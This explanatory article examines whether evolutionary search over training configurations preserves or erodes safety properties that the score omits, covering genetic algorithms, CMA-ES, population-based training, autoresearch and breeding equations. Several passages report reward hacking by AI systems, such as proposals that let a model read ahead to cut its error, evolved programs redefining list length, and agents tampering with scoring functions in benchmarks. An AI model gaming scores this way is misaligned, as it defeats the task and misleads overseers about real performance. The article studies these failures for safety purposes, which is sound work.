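# Evolutionary search over training configurations: does selecting for performance keep models safe?

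## What is evolutionary search over training configurations, and what could go wrong with it?

Evolutionary search over training configurations is an automated way of choosing the settings for training a machine-learning model. A developer starts with several sets of settings, trains one model with each set, and scores the finished models. The search program discards the sets that produced the worst scores and alters or combines the rest to make a new batch. This cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the computing budget runs out. The terminology comes from biology. The current sets of settings are called the population, and each round is a generation. Changing a set at random is mutation, and combining parts of two sets is crossover. Many papers call the score "fitness".

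The score usually measures how well the model does its task. It often leaves out other things developers want, such as a chatbot refusing to help with a crime or a fraud detector treating older and younger customers alike. A search that runs for many generations can then change the model in ways that nobody chose or measured.

### Hyperparameters, configurations and data

A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training data. The training program also has its own settings, called hyperparameters, which someone fixes from outside and the model does not learn. For example, the learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size controls how many examples the program processes before each move. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameters.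 It can also include larger choices, such as the number of layers in the network or the proportions in which a developer blends several trained models into one.

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much these choices matter with a 2015 experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The experimenters tuned seven hyperparameters, including the length of the word sequences the model counted and the strength of a penalty on large weights. With all seven tuned, logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 92.22% for the best neural network in the comparison.

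A training program cannot choose many of its own hyperparameters well. For example, the penalty on large weights exists to stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A program that could set the penalty while minimising error on those same examples would set it as low as possible, whatever the data. The developer therefore needs a validation set, a collection of examples kept out of training and used only to compare the finished models. Picking the best of many configurations makes the winner's validation result too optimistic, so an unbiased estimate of its quality requires a third collection, the test set.

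There is also usually no formula that predicts a configuration's score. The only sure way to find the score is to train the model and measure it, which takes a lot of computing. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly a million hours of graphics processor time, to find rules for just two hyperparameters. It found that the best learning rate depends on both model size and the amount of data, and that the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data.

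Rules like these reduce the need for trials but don't eliminate it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) still used small-scale experiments, on models of roughly 5 and 10 billion parameters, to fit a formula for a larger model. That formula put the best learning rate at 0.00051, while a formula published for a different model gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for differences in the training schedule. The paper also reports that the fitted rule depends strongly on which dataset was used to measure the model's error, so the best value of even the most basic setting depends on how performance is measured.

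### An inner process and an outer process

Franceschi and colleagues write the whole problem as one optimisation nested inside another. Call the configuration λ, the training data D and the validation set V. The inner process is the training run A, which turns data and a configuration into a model h:

h = A(D, λ)

The outer process compares finished models using a metric M, and looks for the configuration with the best value of

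f(λ) = M(h, V)

In this standard form, M takes a whole model, with perhaps billions of weights, and returns a single score, which is all that the outer process uses. If two configurations produce models with equal scores, the search treats them as equal, even if one model will explain how to build a bomb and the other declines. Evolutionary search is one of several ways to run the outer process. Others, such as random trial and statistical prediction, pick the next configuration differently but are guided by the same score.

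*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the two levels in a search over real training recipes. The search replaced random mutation with a language model that proposed changes to a recipe, from new hyperparameter values to new training algorithms. An automated system wrote the code for each proposal, ran the training and returned the score. Each generation tested 50 or 80 proposals. Some were variants that combined the strengths of earlier proposals that had beaten the starting recipe, and the rest were new ideas. The share of variants began at half and grew.

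The researchers ran this on two problems. The first was to improve a small language model's mathematics through further training, scored by accuracy on validation problems. Within ten generations, accuracy rose from 48.0% under the starting recipe to 69.4%, slightly above the best human entry at 68.8%. The second was to train a small language model from scratch, with a score based on its error in predicting validation text after 25 minutes of training. The winning recipe cut the time needed to reach a target error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human recipe took only 2.1. Neither score measured safety. That is unremarkable for small research models, but a company that ran the same loop on a product would also be selecting recipes without measuring safety.

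### What "safe" means here

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) uses the definition of AI safety that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, which is about accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. Experiments need a narrower concept, the safety property, which is a measurable trait of the trained model that is relevant to harm. An omitted property is a safety property that matters to the developer but is not part of the score. Researchers have measured four omitted properties often enough for the results to be useful here.

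The most familiar is refusing harmful requests. Refusal fits Lehman's definition a little loosely, since the user is the one seeking harm, but a model that complies still fails to do what its developer intended. Testers give the model a set of harmful requests, often inside a jailbreak (wording designed to get past its training), and report the attack success rate, where lower is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define this rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another model.

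Safety scores are less reliable than they look. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack method with a 65% success rate is not necessarily better than one with a 40% rate, because the two figures may rest on different definitions of success or on a judge that makes systematic mistakes. They add that most jailbreaking studies treat safety and refusal as the same thing, which other researchers increasingly question. The choice of test prompts can also reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters that was trained further on school mathematics. Afterward, it was much less harmful than the original model on one set of harmful prompts but more harmful on another. Anyone who claims that a search "kept the model safe" therefore needs to specify which test they used.

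Resistance to manipulated inputs is a broader property that also applies to models that never hold a conversation. In work from 2015 that Lehman cites, Nguyen and colleagues used evolutionary search to produce a varied set of images that a vision model confidently misidentified. Testers can report an attack success rate here too, which is the share of manipulated inputs that the model gets wrong.

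Equal error rates across groups matter wherever a model makes decisions about people. According to *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), one common standard requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates between groups. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) studied a bank-fraud case. A false positive in that case is an honest applicant whom the bank turns away, so the test compares the share of honest applicants turned away in each age group.

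The last property is that the model doesn't game its reward, meaning it doesn't get a high score by some route other than doing the work. Testers plant shortcuts in a task and count how often the model takes them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the shortcuts include skipping verification steps and tampering with the scoring functions. The rate was 13.9% with post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and 0.6% without it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants its shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, which are close to the setting of a configuration search. Across seven leading AI agents, 57.1% of runs involved reward hacking, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. These tasks always had a loophole within reach, so the result measures how readily agents use loopholes, not how often loopholes turn up in ordinary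 work.

### Side effects and reward hacking

A score can go wrong in two different ways, and Lehman keeps them apart.

A negative side effect is damage that a system does while achieving its intended goal. In Lehman's example, a robot crosses a room and knocks over an expensive vase. Its score for reaching the other side is correct, but the scoring includes no penalty for breaking things along the way.

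Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the intended result. For example, an office-cleaning robot that earns a point for every mess it clears up can earn more by making new messes and clearing those up too, so the office never gets clean.

Side effects and reward hacking both occur in real systems. In the bank-fraud case, Cruz and colleagues report that the models that caught the most fraud also had unequal false positive rates, so they wrongly flagged honest applicants from some groups more often than others. This is a side effect, because the models did catch fraud. Si and colleagues encountered reward hacking while building their system. Several times, a proposal altered the model so that it could read ahead in the text it was supposed to predict, which lowered the error without the model learning anything useful. The researchers responded by freezing the evaluation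 settings and making the final check reveal the text one piece at a time.

Reward hacking is still a problem in recent evolutionary search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, which evolves computer programs rather than training configurations. Reward hacking was a frequent failure. One evolved program defined its own type of list and changed what a list's length meant. The system's automated critic, which looked for known loopholes before each run, helped, but hacks remained common. Earlier literature probably understates the problem, because experimenters tended to fix the scoring and run the search again, and Lehman notes that such failed attempts often went unreported.

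The two failures call for different checks. Someone who checks whether the office is clean will catch the robot that makes messes, and a better score for cleanliness will stop it. A better measure of whether the robot arrives will not protect the vase. Someone has to anticipate that harm, and Lehman doubts that a designer can list every such harm in advance. He also points out that evolutionary experiments mostly took place in bare simulated rooms with nothing to break, so side effects had little chance to appear. For training configurations, the side effect is the harder case. The winning model may be as capable as its score suggests and may also have become easier to talk into harmful answers, which capability tests would not reveal.

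### Preserved, eroded or left to chance

If the score doesn't measure safety, the search could preserve safety, erode it, or leave it to chance, and there is a reasonable argument for each.

If a property conflicts with the score, selecting for the score erodes that property. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) reports an inverse relation between accuracy and fairness, and concludes that tuning for accuracy alone leads the search to less fair configurations. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using the marks improves the score on the hospital's own images, so selecting on that score favours models that use them, and these models are unreliable where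 doctors haven't yet drawn the marks.

D'Amour and colleagues, though, mainly argue that chance determines which model training produces. A training process can usually produce many different models with almost the same score on held-back data. The researchers found that such models could behave quite differently under stress tests of robustness and fairness, even when their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A process that responds only to the score will return an arbitrary one of these models.

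Studies of language models have found similar results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning a small model repeatedly with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models and found that which jailbreaks work on a model depends much more on its individual pretraining run than on the data used. However, the choice of data had a large effect on how often jailbreaks worked overall. A configuration can therefore change a model's general level of safety, while many of the details depend on chance.

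Retraining the winning configuration with new seeds also helps tell erosion from chance. If selection on the score causes a defect, the defect should appear in every retrained model. If it appears in only some of them, the cause is more likely chance, and a safety test of one winner is weak evidence about the configuration.

Safety could also be preserved if the traits that raise the score also made the model safer, or if the hyperparameters being searched had little effect on safety. The bank-fraud study is somewhat encouraging. Cruz and colleagues trained 10,000 configurations on each of three datasets and found that fairness varied widely at every level of performance, so there were fairer configurations near the top of the ranking. But a search based only on performance can't distinguish them from unfair ones with similar scores.

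## How do the main algorithms decide what to keep, and do they find good settings?

Evolutionary algorithms differ in what they carry over from one generation to the next. Most keep settings, one keeps only a summary of where good settings lie, and one keeps the trained models themselves. This affects how easily a defect that the score misses can spread.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

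A genetic algorithm starts by encoding each configuration as a list that a program can cut up and change. For example, a developer tuning a small image classifier might write each configuration as a list of three numbers for the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (full passes through the training data). The program usually represents the learning rate and batch size on a logarithmic scale, because doubling a learning rate has a roughly similar effect whether it starts at 0.001 or 0.01.

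The program picks six configurations at random, trains a model with each, and scores the models by their accuracy on the validation set. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

| Configuration | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 10 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 256 | 10 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 128 | 20 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 64 | 5 | 84% |
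| 5 | 0.0001 | 64 | 3 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 32 | 5 | 61% |

The next step is selection. Truncation selection keeps a fixed share from the top, here configurations 1, 2 and 3, and discards the rest. Tournament selection draws a few configurations at random and makes the best of them a parent, then repeats the draw for the next parent. With tournaments of two, the six configurations form 15 possible pairs. Configuration 1 wins all five of its pairs, so it becomes the parent a third of the time. Configuration 5 beats only configuration 6, so it still has a 1 in 15 chance. Larger tournaments reduce the chances of weak configurations, so tournament size sets the selection pressure.

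Both rules use only the order of the scores, so the outcome would be the same if configuration 6 had scored 10% instead of 61%. A lead of a tenth of a percentage point is also enough to win a place, no matter how much worse the winner is on something the score doesn't measure.

Suppose the program uses truncation. It first copies configuration 1 into the next generation unchanged, a step called elitism, so the best recorded score never falls. It fills the other five places by crossover, taking each of a child's three values at random from one of two parents. Each of the children's 15 values then has a one-in-five chance of mutating, so about three should change. A mutation doubles or halves the learning rate or batch size, or adds or subtracts five epochs.

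| Configuration | Origin | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept unchanged | 0.001 | 32 | 10 | 88% |
| 7 | 1 and 2, batch size halved | 0.001 | 128 | 10 | 87% |
| 8 | 1 and 3 | 0.001 | 32 | 20 | 90% |
| 9 | 2 and 3, learning rate halved | 0.0015 | 128 | 20 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 and 2 | 0.003 | 32 | 10 | 83% |
| 11 | 1 and 3, five more epochs | 0.0003 | 32 | 15 | 86% |

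Average accuracy rises from 79.3% to 87.5%, and the best result from 88% to 91%. Crossover can fail by combining settings that don't work well together, as in configuration 10. Its high learning rate worked in configuration 2 with a large batch, and its small batch worked in configuration 1 with a lower learning rate.

The next parents are configurations 9, 8 and 1. The program stops when it has used up its budget, reached a target, or gone several generations without improvement. If it keeps one configuration each time, 20 generations take 101 training runs.

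### What the three relatives keep

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, carries no individual configurations forward. It keeps a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to several settings at once, and moves it toward the settings that score well. In the notation of Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, it draws each of the λ new configurations as

x = m + σ · N(0, C)

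Here m is the centre of the distribution, σ is the overall step size, and N(0, C) is random Gaussian noise. The covariance matrix C records how much to vary each setting and which settings to vary together. After scoring, the program takes the μ best configurations and makes their weighted average the new centre:

m′ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wμxμ

The weights add up to 1, and better-ranked configurations get larger ones. Suppose the first six configurations in the example had come from such a distribution, and that the top three receive weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Averaging the learning rate and batch size on logarithmic scales gives a new centre with values that none of the six had: a learning rate of about 0.0012, a batch size of about 81 and about 12 epochs. The program also updates C, so if high learning rates keep succeeding together with large batches, later draws will tend to raise both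 at once, which avoids mismatches like configuration 10. The method works on continuous numbers, so it is less natural for choices such as layer type.

Aging evolution keeps each configuration for a limited time. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used it to design neural networks for recognising images. The search kept a population of 100 trained models. In each cycle, it drew 25 at random, chose the most accurate as the parent, made one random change to the parent's architecture, and trained the result as a new model. It then removed the oldest model, whatever its score. The search did not use crossover.

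Selection pressure was still strong. When 25 models are drawn from 100, with repeats allowed, the best model has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of being drawn, and the parent has about a 93% chance of coming from the top ten.

Aging evolution limits how long each model can stay because training is noisy, and a mediocre architecture can score well once by luck. In ordinary tournament selection, which discards poor scorers, a lucky model can stay for the whole experiment and produce many children. Under aging evolution, an architecture survives only if its descendants inherit it, and it is retrained from scratch each time. Real and colleagues suggest that this retraining filters out lucky scores. They tested the idea in an artificial search where noisy scoring was the only difficulty, and aging evolution did better there too. However, the algorithm returns the most accurate model in its history,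 so luck can still influence the final choice.

Population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, keeps the trained models. It trains a set of models in parallel and compares their scores at intervals. Under the truncation rule, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a run in the bottom 20% with those of a random run in the top 20%. It then changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training. Another version uses a tournament of two, which compares a run with one other run chosen at random and copies the other run if it has the better score.

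A toy problem in the paper shows why copying weights helps. The goal is to maximise 1.2 − (a² + b²), starting from a = b = 0.9, with two training runs. One run can improve only a and the other only b. On its own, the first run brings a to zero but leaves b at 0.9, so it scores 0.39. When the weaker run copies the better one's position every four steps and slightly changes its direction of improvement, each run can build on the other's progress, and the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2.

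In population-based training, a safety defect caused by an unlucky random seed passes to every run that copies the model. In a genetic algorithm or aging evolution, each child starts from fresh weights, so such a defect should usually vanish at the next training run. Population-based training also makes it harder to find the cause of a defect by retraining with new seeds. The model's settings changed many times during training, so a tester would have to replay the whole schedule of changes.

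### Autoresearch, the language-model version

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program in which a language model takes over proposing changes. This AI agent edits the script that trains a second, small language model. The script trains the small model for exactly five minutes, then measures its error on validation text in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. The agent keeps the edit if the error fell and reverts it otherwise. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

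The agent may change anything in the training script, including the architecture and the method for updating the weights. The data preparation and scoring code are in a separate file that it must not change. A third file holds plain-language instructions from the human user.

According to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, so at least part of the gain carried over. Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, which had long used random variation and evolutionary algorithms for the same purpose. Karpathy answered that the older searches over network designs were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

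Autoresearch resembles a genetic algorithm with a population of one. Each step mutates one parent into one child and keeps the better of the two. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes it as hill climbing guided by a language model. It differs from a typical genetic algorithm in that it has no crossover, it encodes a whole program instead of a fixed list of settings, and its mutations are not random, since the agent can reason about why an earlier edit failed. *Rehearse* (2026) contrasts the loop with systems such as AlphaEvolve, which keep archives of scored programs and can return to any of them. The search by Si and colleagues falls in between, with large batches of proposals and a language model combining the better ones.

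Keeping only the current best makes the loop simple, but it has two weaknesses. A lucky result stays until something beats it, and in one session the agent kept a change of random seed. The search can also get stuck when every small edit makes the result worse. *Bilevel Autoresearch* added an outer loop in which a language model wrote new search rules, some of which forced the agent to try directions it tended to avoid. The average improvement was 0.045 bits per byte, compared with 0.009 without the outer loop, although results varied widely between runs. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) instead added a statistical model to help choose experiments. Progress levelled off, then resumed after the language model revised the list of things to vary.

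Researchers now use the same loop outside model training. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each spent 66 hours improving a program that finds stable shapes for molecules.

### Do they find good settings?

The usual baselines are random search, which tries configurations without learning from the results, and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next trial.

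Evolutionary methods generally beat random search. Real and colleagues ran aging evolution, random search and a reinforcement-learning search five times each, training 20,000 models per run. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, both higher than random search's, and evolution improved faster early on. Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training with random search using the same number of parallel runs. Population-based training raised average performance from random search's 93% of human level to 106% on a set of 3D navigation tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. On the navigation tasks, copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters gave smaller gains than copying both.

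Whether CMA-ES or Bayesian optimisation does better depends on the number of trials. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, write that Bayesian methods are often best with fewer than about ten trials per hyperparameter, and that CMA-ES tends to do better with more. CMA-ES also suits parallel computing because it can draw a whole generation of settings at once.

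More recently, *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods, old and new, on Karpathy's autoresearch problem. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, not counting time spent running the language models. Each trial lasted five minutes, and the researchers repeated every search with three random seeds. All methods started from Karpathy's default settings, which gave about 0.991 bits per byte.

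Most methods chose values for 14 hyperparameters that the researchers had extracted from the training script. The classical methods were random search, CMA-ES and two forms of Bayesian optimisation, TPE and SMAC. LLAMBO, tested in two versions, uses a language model within Bayesian optimisation. One version of Karpathy's agent could change only the 14 settings, while the other could rewrite the code. The researchers also built a hybrid called Centaur, in which CMA-ES runs the search and, in 30% of trials, passes its current centre, step size and covariance matrix to a language model. The language model could then replace the configuration CMA-ES had proposed, and it nearly always did. In one trial it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better.

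The table gives the main results, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last column is the share of trials that crashed because the model needed too much memory.

| Method | Best bits per byte | Memory crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
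| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO (version faithful to its paper) | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical methods. The hybrid's lead supports this, but the ranking just below it is much less certain, because three seeds are too few to order such close results. TPE and the code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002, around a tenth of the variation between seeds. CMA-ES results ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829 depending on the seed, which covers most of the table's top half. The language models also date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

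The poor result for random search is more reliable, and crashes explain only part of it. A crash took less than 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 full training runs, compared with about 280 for TPE. Its successful runs were worse on average because random search doesn't concentrate on promising areas. The agent limited to 14 settings almost never crashed, but it stayed so close to the default settings that it barely improved on them.

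Other comparisons suggest that much of a language model's advantage comes from a good starting point. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, gave AI agents five attempts to improve the hyperparameters in each of 30 research projects. On a scale where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407, GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, random search scored −0.034 and TPE scored −0.113. These scores count only the fifth attempt, not the best of the five, which puts random search at a disadvantage because its last attempt is no better informed than its first. The benchmark included no evolutionary method. For models trained on tables of data, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) traces a language model's apparent advantage to the sensible default configuration it started from. A classical search with the same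 start matched the language model within a few trials and then outperformed it.

The advantage of starting well may be larger when the choices include whole architectures. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two language models designed systems to detect car collisions in dashcam video. After 50 experiments, the language models' best average precision was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in results. Li's comparison with TPE is much less useful, because TPE could only choose among configurations that the language models had proposed.

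There is also little evidence so far that a language-model search needs a population. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, gave six research agents the same underlying model and 100 steps on each of 18 machine-learning problems. The autoresearch loop averaged an improvement of 0.192 on held-out tests, compared with 0.193 for the best method, a much more complicated tree search. OpenEvolve, which maintains a population of programs, finished in the middle. Its programs were varied but stayed close to the starting point. Zou and colleagues found that keep-if-better works well when many small edits help, and that broader searches do better when improvements are rare. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from three runs per condition. It attributes this to language models proposing changes within a narrow range of sensible values, which may contain only one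 peak.

These results suggest that a competent search finds good settings and that several kinds of search do about equally well. The choice of score is therefore likely to matter more for safety than the choice of algorithm.

### What the comparisons left unmeasured

None of this shows whether the winning models were safe. Ferreira and colleagues report validation error, memory crashes and the variety of configurations tried. Their model has about 50 million parameters and trains for five minutes to predict text. It doesn't follow instructions, so testing whether it refuses harmful ones would mean little. When they write that a method learned which regions are "safe", they mean regions where the program doesn't run out of memory. Similarly, the "catastrophic failures" in *Greedy Is a Strong Default* are models with accuracy below chance.

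Real and colleagues also measured how much computation a finished model needs, which was not part of their score. Evolution and reinforcement learning produced about equally accurate models, but the evolved ones needed less computation. The researchers suggest that evolution may have selected for speed by accident. Many machines trained models at the same time, so a fast model finished sooner, entered the population earlier and had more chances to become a parent. They did not test this explanation. Models from random search needed about as little computation as the evolved ones, so it is also possible that reinforcement learning drifted toward designs that need more computation. In either case, two searches that used the same score and reached similar accuracy produced models that differed in a property the score did not include.

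### A score needs no slope

Evolutionary search can optimize for more kinds of measures than the training process inside it. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error and then moves every weight in the direction that reduces it. This requires a differentiable measure, meaning one that changes smoothly enough to have a slope. Many things developers care about have no usable slope, such as whether a program crashed or how many of 200 requests a model refused. Evolutionary search can still use these measures because it only has to compare how well configurations did. Jaderberg and colleagues state that their scoring function need not be differentiable or match the measure used in training, although the two should be correlated.

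They demonstrated this with machine translation. Each model trained in the usual way, while the search selected on BLEU, a measure of how closely the output's wording matches human translations. Gradient descent usually can't optimise BLEU directly. Selecting on it raised the test score to 22.65, from 22.30 for a baseline whose settings had already been extensively tuned. Karpathy makes a similar point about autoresearch, which he thinks can improve "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". The problems in *FML-bench* include fairness, privacy and resistance to manipulated inputs, and the agents worked on those measures through the same loop they used for accuracy. A developer could likewise include an attack success rate in the score. Random search and Bayesian optimisation share this advantage, since they also need only the score.

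The practical limit is the amount of evaluation required. A search that tries 300 configurations and tests each model on 500 harmful prompts needs judgments on 150,000 answers. A shorter test takes less work but is less precise. With 20 prompts, the attack success rate can only change in steps of five percentage points, so many configurations will tie and the search will have little basis for choosing between them.

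The memory crashes in the study by Ferreira and colleagues show how a property without a slope can guide a search. The researchers gave every crashed trial an error of 100, compared with about 1 for a successful trial. Random search, which ignores past results, crashed in 56% of its trials, while CMA-ES crashed in 16% and TPE in 11%. SMAC received the same penalties but still crashed in 36%. The version of LLAMBO faithful to its paper also had access to the failed trials and crashed in 48%. The other version hid them from the language model that predicts results and crashed in 61%. Putting a property into the score therefore helps only if the search method receives that information and uses it well.

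## What does selecting on one score do to a property the score leaves out?

Selecting on a score can change a safety property that the score leaves out, if the two are correlated. In dairy cattle, for example, the genetic correlation between milk yield and the percentage of fat in the milk is about −0.3, so a farmer who breeds only from the highest-yielding families tends to get milk with a lower percentage of fat. The equations breeders use to predict such changes also apply to training configurations, with the score in place of milk yield and the safety property in place of fat percentage.

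### The Price equation

The most general of these equations comes from George Price, who published it in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes Price's remark that the mathematics applies "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". With fitness scaled to an average of 1, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait of a trained model, such as its resistance to manipulated inputs, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from one generation to the next. Reproductive success, w, is the number of places a configuration fills in the next generation divided by the average number.

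The covariance Cov(w, z) is the part of the change that comes from selection. It is negative if configurations with more offspring tend to have less of the trait, and positive if they tend to have more. The other term, E(w Δz), is the part that comes from transmission. For each parent, Δz is its children's average trait minus its own, and E(w Δz) averages this over all parents, weighted by their number of children. This term covers everything other than selection, including mutation, crossover and the effect of a new random seed.

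The derivation takes one line. If z′ is the average trait of a configuration's children, the new population average is E(wz′), so

Δz̄ = E(wz′) − E(z) = [E(wz) − E(z)] + E(w(z′ − z))

The part in square brackets is the covariance of w and z, because the average of w is 1.

The six image-classifier configurations from the earlier genetic algorithm example show how this works. The table adds an invented robustness figure for each, which is the share of manipulated images that the model classifies correctly. A child with two parents counts as half a place for each parent.

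| Configuration | Accuracy | Robustness | Places in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 40% | 3 |
| 2 | 87% | 42% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 86% | 44% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 84% | 45% | 0 |
| 5 | 70% | 47% | 0 |
| 6 | 61% | 46% | 0 |

The population starts with an average robustness of 44%. The parents average 41.5% when each is weighted by the number of places it fills in the next generation, so the selection term is −2.5 points. If the six models in that generation average 42.5%, the transmission term is +1 point and the total change is −1.5 points.

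Because w counts places rather than scores, the equation also includes advantages that the score leaves out. For example, if faster models did become parents more often in the search by Real and colleagues, speed covaried with w even though it wasn't part of the score.

The Price equation is an identity, true of any two populations linked by descent, so it makes no prediction by itself. Some biologists dismiss it as a tautology, but Frank defends it as a way of separating selection from everything else. It also can't be used to follow a population through several rounds without further assumptions, because each round can change the covariance. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, used Price's result to examine genetic algorithms and found that the usual explanation of their success assumes a correlation between the scores of parents and children. Safety can erode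 over many generations only if a parent's score is similarly correlated with its children's safety.

### Predicting one generation

A prediction requires an assumption about how the score and the safety property vary together. The usual one is joint normality, a bell curve in two dimensions. Call the score x and the safety property y, with standard deviations σx and σy and correlation r. The best prediction of y from x is then a straight line:

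y = ȳ + r (σy / σx)(x − x̄) + e

The last term, e, is the part of y that the score doesn't predict. Keeping only the top scorers raises the average of x by i standard deviations, or i · σx, where i is the selection intensity. Under joint normality e is independent of x, so its average among the top scorers is still zero. Only the middle term moves, and σx cancels out:

change in y = i · r · σy

The correlated response is the change in the left-out property among the configurations that survive selection. It is the product of selection intensity, correlation and standard deviation. The same product appears in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selective breeding.

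For a large population, selection intensity depends only on the share kept. It equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, divided by that share. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, lists intensities of 0.798 for the top half, 1.400 for the top 20%, 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%.

Suppose a population of language models refuses 85% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between refusal and the score is −0.3. Keeping the top 20% changes the average refusal rate by

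1.40 × (−0.3) × 5 = −2.1 points

The survivors' average refusal rate is therefore 82.9%. Keeping only the top 1% would instead lower the average by 4.0 points. Small populations lose slightly less, because their best members are less extreme. With ten configurations, the top two have an average intensity of about 1.27, so the expected loss is 1.9 points. The bell curve is only an approximation, since refusal rates can't exceed 100%, and it is a poor one when most models refuse nearly everything.

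### What the next generation inherits

The 2.1-point change is among the selected parents, and their children may not inherit all of it. Breeders calculate the response in the next generation as R = h²S, where S is the change among the parents and h² is the heritability. In an algorithm that retrains each child from scratch, the heritable part of a trait is the part caused by the settings, not the random seed.

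It is not enough to multiply the loss among the parents by the heritability of the safety property. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives an example in which selection on one trait raises a second by 5 units among the parents, and the second trait has a heritability of 0.3. The obvious prediction for the offspring is 1.5 units, but the real change could be positive, negative or zero. It depends on the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits, r_A, and the full formula is

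change in y among offspring = i · hx · hy · r_A · σy

where hx and hy are the square roots of the two heritabilities. If some lucky seeds made models both more accurate and less likely to refuse, the trained models would show a negative correlation. With no such link between the settings themselves, r_A would be zero, and retraining with new seeds would on average undo the loss.

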